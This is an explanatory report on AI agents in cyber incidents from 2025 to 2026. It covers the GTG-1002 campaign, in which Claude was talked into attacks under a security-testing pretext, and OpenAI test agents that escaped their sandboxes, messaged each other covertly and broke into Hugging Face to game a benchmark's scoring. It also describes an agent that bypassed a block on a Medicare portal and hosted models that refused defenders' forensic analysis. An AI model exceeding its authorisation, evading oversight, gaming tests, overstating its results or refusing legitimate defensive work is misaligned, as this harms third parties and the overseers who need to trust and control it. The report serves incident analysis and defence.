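Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

People chose each target. Their software then divided the work into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude, which surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The agents waited for a person's approval at a few points, such as before breaking in or taking data out. In a shorter account published under the same title, Anthropic estimates four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

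Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this mainly from the pace and volume of the requests. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November, and within two weeks the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify.

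Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. The bans probably didn't end the whole campaign, because Anthropic found signs that the operators had given other teams lasting access to some networks, and those teams could continue without Claude.

### Why each task looked legitimate

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented the campaign as defensive testing. They also gave each instance of Claude only a small piece of the work.

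Companies pay security firms to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Such a firm lists a client's servers, checks whether an old password still works and notes which databases a thief could have reached. A thief does the same things in much the same order. A model asked to check whether a password opens a server can't see whether the server's owner agreed, so it is in the same position as the supplier's portal in the earlier example. The operator can claim to have a contract, or even paste one into the conversation, but the model usually can't call the client to check.

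The operators split up the work, so no instance had information about all 30 targets. An instance with the full list might have identified it as unusual for one team to be testing banks, chemical companies and several governments at once. A more capable model would have had the same difficulty, because the information it needed was outside its session.

The same person can do both kinds of work on the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into two companies and extorted them. The criminal also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws.

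A vendor that refused every task resembling an attack would also turn away security firms. Anthropic argues that defenders need the same abilities, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells Claude to defenders, but a blanket refusal would still hurt them.

### What Anthropic could see and the targets could not

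Each target could at best see someone probing its own servers. Anthropic had the prompts, including the cover story, and knew which accounts had sent them and when. It could also compare sessions over many days and across targets. According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection.

A real security firm also works for weeks and has many clients, so persistence alone doesn't prove harm. But a vendor can ask the targeted organisations whether they ordered a test. Anthropic contacted affected organisations, though it has not explained how it ruled out genuine testing.

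A vendor can also compare its account records with outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

The vendor's view also has gaps. The vendor learns what happened on a target's computers only from what the agent sends back to the model and what the model then writes. Claude sometimes reported successes that had not occurred, so a break-in recorded in the logs may not have happened. Anthropic stresses that it can see only the use of Claude. If GTG-1002 gave part of the work to another vendor's model, or to one on its own machines, that part is missing from Anthropic's account. A banned operator can switch to such a model, where the vendor can no longer see what it does.

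### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers soon questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. The AI Incident Database's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) records an Ars Technica article about their doubts. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* cites experts who thought Anthropic had played down the human role. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "marketing guff", though he acknowledged that AI is "a super boost".

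Card's remark appears in a BleepingComputer article that Digitpatrox reposted. Much of the scepticism in the article is about the lack of indicators of compromise, traces such as IP addresses and file names that defenders can look for in their own records. Without them, a company that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't check whether it was a target, and nobody outside Anthropic could test the claim that China was responsible. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

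The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define the unit of work. In one example from its report, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people accounted for only 3 to 5% of the total working time. Their share would be much larger if the measure included choosing targets and building the software.

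Anthropic also corrected its summary's claim about speed, changing "thousands of requests per second" a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing, which shows that the work was automated. But ordinary scanning software can also send several requests per second, so the rate is little evidence of who or what made the decisions.

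Some critics pointed out that only a few of about 30 attempts succeeded. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents were very effective, but it is weak evidence about how much of the work they did, because an agent can do 90% of the work and still do it badly.

Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism. Its September 2026 report gives indicators of compromise for several later operations, including IP addresses and domains that the attackers used. Other defenders can use these to check the newer cases, but not to verify the account of GTG-1002.

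### Two vendors' models and nine Mexican agencies

SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that an operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after GTG-1002. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. That is a clearer measure than Anthropic's percentage of "tactical work", but the two figures can't be compared because they measure different things.

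This operator also pretended to be doing legitimate testing, at first as part of a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the intrusions. According to Check Point, another security company, Gambit's researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts.

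Accounts of the case differ. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), published the day the story broke, describes about a month of activity by one unknown user. Live Science, writing after Gambit's technical report of 10 April, describes two and a half months of activity by a small group. It also quotes Gambit's figure of 195 million stolen identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the total presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes that the authorities denied the breach but still classes it as a real incident, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis.

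As with MJ Rathbun's agent, an investigator would have to combine the vendors' logs, because Anthropic's would cover only the work done with Claude and OpenAI's only what the operator sent to GPT-4.1. Splitting the work between vendors can also make a request look more innocent. If an operator has one model break into an archive and another summarise the files, the second vendor may see only a request for help with documents. Gambit could see that the operator used both models because its evidence came from the attacker's side.

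Other operators divide their work in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of cases in which banned users seemed to rely on several models. One group, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. This could help vendors connect activity spread across their models, but one of them has to notice something suspicious first.

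### Linking separate attacks

Gambit had the attacker's servers to work from. Most defenders have only scattered incidents and need to work out which belong together. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested software for this in a somewhat different situation, where the agents are the victims. An attacker hides instructions in material that a company's agents will read, targeting several agents at different times.

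For example, the company's coding agent might read a comment with a hidden instruction to send out a secret key. A safety filter flags the action and closes the case. Minutes later the customer-service agent receives a reworded version, and then the data-analysis agent receives a third. Each filter has processed only one odd event. But the company's agents all send their traffic through a shared gateway, which records the prompts, the tools each agent used, whether each tool worked, and the times.

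The method compares every pair of sessions in three respects. Structure is the order in which the agent used its tools and what it did when one failed. Timing covers the gaps between those steps. Style is based on sequences of three to five characters in the prompt, which reflect the writer's punctuation and habitual phrasing. Each comparison produces a similarity, with 1 for an identical pattern, and the researchers combine the three:

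score = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

Two sessions with a structural similarity of 0.8 and a stylistic similarity of 0.5 would score 0.68. The researchers chose the weights by testing combinations on labelled data, which left timing with a weight of zero.

Language models generated most of the test data, because no public collection of such campaigns existed. Of the 2,000 sessions, 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns of several sessions. A profile gave each invented attacker recognisable habits by setting its writing style and preferred tools, but real attackers may be less consistent.

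The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a random pair from different campaigns. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method or test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.818 |
| Structure alone | 0.78 |
| Style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |
| Best comparison based on single-session detectors' scores | 0.522 |
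| Best language model asked to group the sessions | 0.506 |
| Full method, attackers vary wording, timing and tool order | 0.807 |
| Full method, only attacks with the same type of payload | 0.599 |
| Full method, attackers change style and share styles with others | 0.599 |

Detectors that judge one session at a time were almost useless for linking attacks, because two attacks can look equally dangerous and have nothing else in common. The full method did much better, and it worked nearly as well when the attackers used disguises fixed beforehand. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who can see the scores and adjust to them.

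The last two rows of the table are more worrying. In the style test, the method had to recognise one attacker writing in two styles and separate different attackers who shared a style. Matching on style alone scored 0.271, far worse than guessing, because it matched different attackers who wrote alike. Matching on structure alone still scored 0.686. A good part of the headline result therefore came from the writing styles the researchers assigned. In small trials on real agent software, the full method scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

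Base rates are a problem here too. The 2,000 sessions form almost two million pairs, and at least 97% of those pairs are unrelated to a shared campaign. When the researchers had the software group all the sessions, the result scored only 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because harmless sessions from similar work also clustered together. Park and colleagues therefore recommend the method for deciding which sessions an analyst should review together, and advise against using it to block anything automatically.

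It would not have linked the two halves of the Mexican case, because it assumes a single gateway inside one organisation. To compare sessions this way, two vendors would have to share information about their customers' prompts, and even a scrambled record of someone's style can reveal how that person writes. The researchers suggest cryptographic methods that compare such records without disclosing them, but did not build any.

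### Vendor reports up to late 2026

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google also publishes reports on the misuse of its Gemini models. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* summarises one on late 2025, which describes malware that calls a hosted model while it runs and has it write new code. These calls leave records with the model's vendor, though the victim may notice only the damage.

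Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't show how common misuse is, but it suggests that GTG-1002's methods have spread. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. Free software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it.

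The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that identifies which account the vendor should charge. Whoever steals one can use the model at the owner's expense, and the activity appears in the vendor's logs under the owner's account. The activist switched between several stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters also used a key they had stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. If those organisations had asked the vendor to search its logs, the search would have led first to the victim whose key was stolen.

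Fraudulent resellers make this worse by selling cheap access to Claude through stolen keys, so the account in the log may belong to neither the reseller nor the customer. The resellers replace each key when it stops working.

Vendors also depend on outside tips, as Anthropic did in the Mexican case. Researchers from the All Eyes on Wagner project also alerted Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic writes that it can't see an influence operation once the material is published, and that it then relies on public sources and other companies' data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes an investigation in which the company had to search the open internet for activity that matched what a user had described.

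Before publication, however, a vendor may see connections that readers can't. In another case, Anthropic linked about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one account. The account's owner, a French advertising agency, had used Claude to rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Highly automated activity is easier for a vendor to notice, but in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step. A vendor that looked mainly for rapid, sustained requests like GTG-1002's could miss an operator who worked slowly and gave Claude one instruction at a time.

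## The Hugging Face intrusion and other breaches discovered late

Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in the records of its own customers' activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which stopped them a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. Detection should have been easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI both supplied the models and ran the agents.

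### A test that reached the internet

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it, then retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data on the target, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

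According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with other agents. On Saturday 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their keys when they processed it. Later that day agents began to run commands on one of these servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on a total of 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

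Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The only customer content it found that they had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

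News reports called these agents rogue, and they come closer to the strict meaning of the word than the agents in the earlier cases. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI knew they were doing it. But OpenAI could still stop them, and did soon after it began investigating.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals from this system revealed the break-in. According to the company's later account, reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of its security had produced signals during the attack, but the system didn't rate them as serious enough and nothing connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that it lost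 time because the attack came on a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company still didn't know who was responsible. Much of what it had inferred turned out to be right:

| What Hugging Face wrote on 16 July | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion | Correct |
| The system seemed to be built on a tool for security research | Close, since OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test |
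| The model was either a hosted one tricked out of its safeguards or a freely available one without restrictions | Neither; it was mostly an unreleased model that its own maker was testing with reduced safeguards |
| The case matched the industry's forecasts of an "agentic attacker" | True of the method, but no person had ordered an attack |

The pace of the activity, its many short-lived sandboxes and its use of public services to send commands pointed to agents. In the terms used earlier, Hugging Face had detection and part of a fingerprint but no attribution, and its evidence could not show whether a human had wanted the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters report, says the FBI knew of the hack well before OpenAI noticed it.

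Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the same break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that the model was Chinese.

### Hosted models refused the forensic work

The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to read one by one in the time they had, so they turned to language models to analyse it. They first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the vendors' safety filters blocked them. According to noze, the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

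GTG-1002 had posed as a security firm and persuaded Claude to help with attacks, but Claude refused to help Hugging Face's staff, who really were defending their company.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The company used it to reconstruct the sequence of events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also meant that the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

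Part of the log came from the attackers' side, as Gambit's evidence had in the Mexican case. The agents launched the attack from a test application they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine running the application, and then matched them with its own server records.

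Much of the traffic was also encoded. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after working out the agents' encoding method and reversing it. So a defender with complete records could still have badly underestimated the theft.

A security firm collected some independent evidence during the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that the firm's monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files. The 544 items listed were uploaded within about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Anyone could have seen them, but like Hugging Face's own evidence, they didn't show whose agents had put them there.

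### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to 16 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. He may not have known of the customer enquiry or not have counted it.

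On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. Its investigators traced the activity to an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI doesn't name. The agents had been keeping tools and stolen data there, and the files included credentials for Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about these credentials so that Hugging Face could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It added that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

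The credentials alone would have proved little, because two unconnected thieves can hold the same stolen password. The storage account and the network name, added to the credentials, made coincidence very unlikely. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the network name before OpenAI got in touch, or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's.

OpenAI would presumably have reported the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had not made the attack public. But if the agents had deleted their files from the storage account, or if OpenAI had closed its own leak without warning the credentials' owner, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a criminal.

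OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after its agents first entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face was thus ready to treat the intrusion as an accident within a day of learning its source, although nothing in its logs had changed.

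### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI didn't lack information. It had the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and every command they had run in its sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
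|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving one another messages in the package service and had reached the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages or grasp their importance |
| 27 June | An agent was scanning the internal network; responders linked this to ExploitGym and to a message board in the package service | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
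| 4–5 July | The package service broke down under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had taken administrator rights | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the known holes; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Accounts connected with the package service were behaving unusually | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and discovered the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

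In OpenAI's defence, agents in ExploitGym are told to attack things, so its operators expect alarms that would worry a bank, such as one for an agent scanning a network. Almost every alarm in such a test is a false positive, and a responder who stopped the test each time would never finish it. OpenAI also says it has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, during unrelated research, was connected to the July intrusion.

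This defence is weaker for 27 June. By then the responders knew that the agents were exchanging messages through a service meant for something else and using it to reach other parts of the network. Neither activity was part of any task. The agents' targets would have been a better signal than the fact that they were attacking.

An earlier response might have changed the model as well as fixed the security holes. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board was available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, agents increasingly sent each other unauthorised messages and tried to probe the surrounding systems. Training rewarded some of this probing. If the company had noticed in May, it could have stopped rewarding the behaviour that later led to the attack.

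OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its commercial products, which were not in use during the test, would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Nobody outside the company has checked this claim, but it is plausible because some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably not allowed.

### From 17,600 actions to 700 agents

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July. Nearly 7,700 of them, or 44%, took place on the Saturday. Hugging Face published its full account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary consistently refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one.

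OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. Two were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

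OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found and used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On the afternoon of 11 July, when the attack was growing quickly, roughly 60% of the material on the board was about it.

Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents gives about 25 each, but this average is not very informative. Hugging Face counted the actions it could recover, mostly through the one machine the attack came from. METR counted agents that took part in any way, including by sharing advice or testing a technique for others. One agent could have issued thousands of the commands while others issued none. Hugging Face had better records than most defenders will ever have, but it could not have worked out from them whether it was facing one agent or several hundred.

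The agents were only partly coordinated. Some divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments, but others got in each other's way. One agent complained in a message that another group had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its queue of commands.

### What the agents were trying to find out

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. This was a natural conclusion from its side, since the customer files the agents opened belonged to ExploitGym and the related benchmark. METR instead concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the agents' answers.

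The reason is that some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, since the vulnerability the agent is supposed to use can't be exploited. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents with an impossible task had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check, on whether the agent found the flag through the intended vulnerability. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected to fail this check. They looked for ways to alter the target, the record of their own actions or the scoring, and broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

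OpenAI had not included the second check in its version of the test. An agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

METR had better evidence of the agents' motive because it could read what they wrote as they worked, whereas Hugging Face could see only what they took. The two readings also overlap, since the same files could have served both purposes and OpenAI's summary still describes looking up solutions as a main driver of the incident. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing mark, and no one had asked them to harm Hugging Face or anybody else.

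METR acknowledges several limits to its work. The transcripts were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. OpenAI decided which period was in scope and could remove confidential information from the report before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. A model's written reasoning may also omit some of what led it to act.

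Some of that reasoning is relevant to whether the agents could have known that the attack was wrong. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized". Another held back for a similar reason, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI could have found such remarks during the attack by searching for them. On Hugging Face's servers, a hesitant agent's commands looked the same as any other agent's. But Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators at Hugging Face, did notice some caution. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

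### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the company's agents reached Hugging Face. Its task was much more ordinary than a hacking test. It was looking up public spending on medicines and visited the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Researchers use this portal to get totals and averages, not individual records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used it in the normal way on 18 June. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent got around the block and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

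The activity also involved three other Australian sites: the national health statistics institute, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the health department of Victoria. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said those visits appeared to be entirely normal and involved only public information. Knowing that the visitor was OpenAI's would not have helped anyone tell which of the four sites it broke into.

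The refusal on the Medicare portal could have been a useful signal, because hardly any legitimate visitor is refused material and then reaches it another way. But the portal was an old system, and the Australian government didn't notice. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the investigation will examine why.

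Cyprus Mail suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Somebody had already used Claude Code against the Mexican government, so it could be the first only among agents without a hostile operator.

OpenAI itself found the Medicare incident while reviewing its models' past behaviour, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the company learned of the incident in August, emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September, and informed Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September. The government made the incident public on 24 September.

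The agent's activity therefore went unnoticed for six to eleven weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found it. OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice. Another two weeks passed before the public heard. The government may be responsible for some of that time, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and text messages showing internal delays.

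### How long the delays were

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had also taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, although there is no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI had described only part of this activity in August, when it reported that an agent had used one exposed credential to look for a biology file.

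An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems in January 2026, according to Security Arsenal (2026), a security company's blog. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion in September, as the fourth such incident it had acknowledged. The blog is a weak source for the details, so the table gives only the dates.

| Case | Date of the act | Who noticed first | Affected party told | Made public |
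|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, main intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, about OpenAI's role (9 days) | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) |
| Hugging Face, earlier probing | 13 May | An outside researcher, for most of it | September (over 3 months) | Partly on 26 August (105 days), the rest in September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September (98 days) |
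| Organisations entered by Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Not reported | Not reported | By 10 September (at least 7 months) |

All the delays are measured from the first day of the act. The main intrusion came to light exceptionally quickly. Hugging Face noticed it within days because hundreds of agents were running thousands of commands on its servers, and it published what it knew before it had identified a culprit. The probing in May and the visit to the Medicare portal were small, did little damage and gave the affected party no obvious reason to look. A cautious agent that takes a few files may stay hidden much longer than a conspicuous one that takes over a network.

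The table can include only breaches that somebody eventually found. OpenAI came across the Medicare case because it was searching its own past records, and Wiedermann-Moeller found the May activity four months later. There are probably other breaches that neither the vendors nor the affected parties have noticed, and their delays would be longer than any in the table.

Outsiders sometimes learned what a vendor's agents had done before the vendor did. OpenAI's agents had also caused trouble at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, traced the activity to OpenAI. The company had the agents' records, but until then it had no reason to check them for activity at RubyGems. Researchers also allege that OpenAI's agents were active on a dormant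 German wiki.

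## Tracing an agent to an account with planted text

When an agent does harm, the affected party and the model vendor often each hold half of the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the halves. An authorised body places distinctive text, which the paper calls a "canary", where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks vendors to search their logs for that text. Unlike signed requests, this method needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator.

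### A reference code in a support message

Suppose an agent writes to a shop's help desk about the same refund hundreds of times a day because its operator never told it when to stop. The shop can't tell who runs the agent, so it reports the messages to an authority, meaning an organisation that vendors have agreed to take requests from, such as a police force or a large platform's abuse team.

The authority makes up a random reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, and the shop includes it in its next reply, at 14:03. The agent's program passes the reply to its language model to decide what to write back, so the code enters the vendor's log, along with the time, the session and the account that made the call. The agent answers at 14:04, which shows that it has read the reply.

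The authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, so it asks every participating vendor to search for the code in calls made between 14:03 and 14:04. One vendor finds it, in only one session. That vendor can read the session, see that the agent is stuck, and warn the operator or suspend the agent. It doesn't have to tell the shop whose account it is. In a serious case, the authorities could get the account details through legal process.

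An accidental match is very unlikely, because the six random characters allow about 2.2 billion codes. Even if a million other sessions in that minute each contained a random code of the same form, the chance of any matching would be about 0.05%.

A more likely mistake is finding the right code in the wrong session. If the shop's staff use an AI assistant to summarise their correspondence, the code will also appear in the logs of that assistant's vendor. An operator who noticed the code could also post it where other people's agents would read it. It is therefore much safer to put the code in a private reply to one correspondent than on a public web page.

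### Markers that survive rewriting

The code works because the agent's program passes on the shop's reply unchanged. An operator who wants to avoid tracing can add a program that rewrites everything before the vendor sees it. In tests reported in the first version of the paper, only about a fifth of the codes survived simple rewording of the chats, although the researchers had told the rewording model to keep them.

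Chocron and colleagues use semantic markers for such operators. These are features of a text's meaning or style rather than its exact wording. They list 30 habits of speech for conversations, such as naming exact streets, giving very precise times, or conceding a point and then reversing it. They list 28 kinds of content for web pages, such as a charity's appeal, a hobby site or a shop's catalogue. The authority picks several markers at random, and a language model works them into the text. The vendor then runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise each marker, on its logged sessions.

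The operator's program can remove semantic markers too, but it may also remove something the agent needs. Suppose a fraudster's agent is exchanging messages with pensioners, one of whom is really an investigator. She writes that she will be at the bank on Station Road at 3:40 on Tuesday. The program can't distinguish her from the real victims, so to remove this marker it has to remove precise times and places from everyone's messages. That makes the agent harder to trace, but it also deprives the agent of information about when and where its victims will be.

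This argument is stronger for some markers than for others. The list for conversations also includes Latin phrases, asides in brackets and rhetorical questions, and a fraudster's agent could work without any of them.

### How many markers have to match

A single habit of speech can't identify a session, since plenty of people give precise times. The vendor therefore declares a match only if a session contains at least *m* of the *k* markers that the authority planted. Suppose each marker seems to be present in an unrelated session with probability *p*, and the markers turn up independently of one another. The probability of a false match is then

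P(false match) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = m to i = k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* markers from *k*.

In the latest messaging test, the researchers set *p* at 0.5% and planted three, five or nine markers. Their strongest opponent knew the list of markers and rewrote those it found as something else. The detection rates in this table are theirs, and the false matches follow from the formula:

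| Markers planted (k) | Markers required (m) | Marked conversations detected despite rewriting | False matches per million unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 75 |
| 9 | 2 | 92% | 880 |
| 9 | 4 | 47% | 0.08 |

So if a vendor searched a million sessions, it would have to accept about 880 innocent candidates to detect an expected 92% of the marked conversations. If it required four markers, a match would almost certainly be right, but the vendor would miss more than half of the marked conversations.

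There would probably be more false matches in practice, because markers tend to occur together. In the paper's hacking tests, unmarked sessions appeared to contain 6.3 of the 28 web markers on average, which makes *p* about 22.5%. The formula then gives a 0.8% chance that at least five of seven markers match, but the researchers measured 3.8%. They intend the vendor to rank the candidates and have its staff review them, rather than penalize a match automatically.

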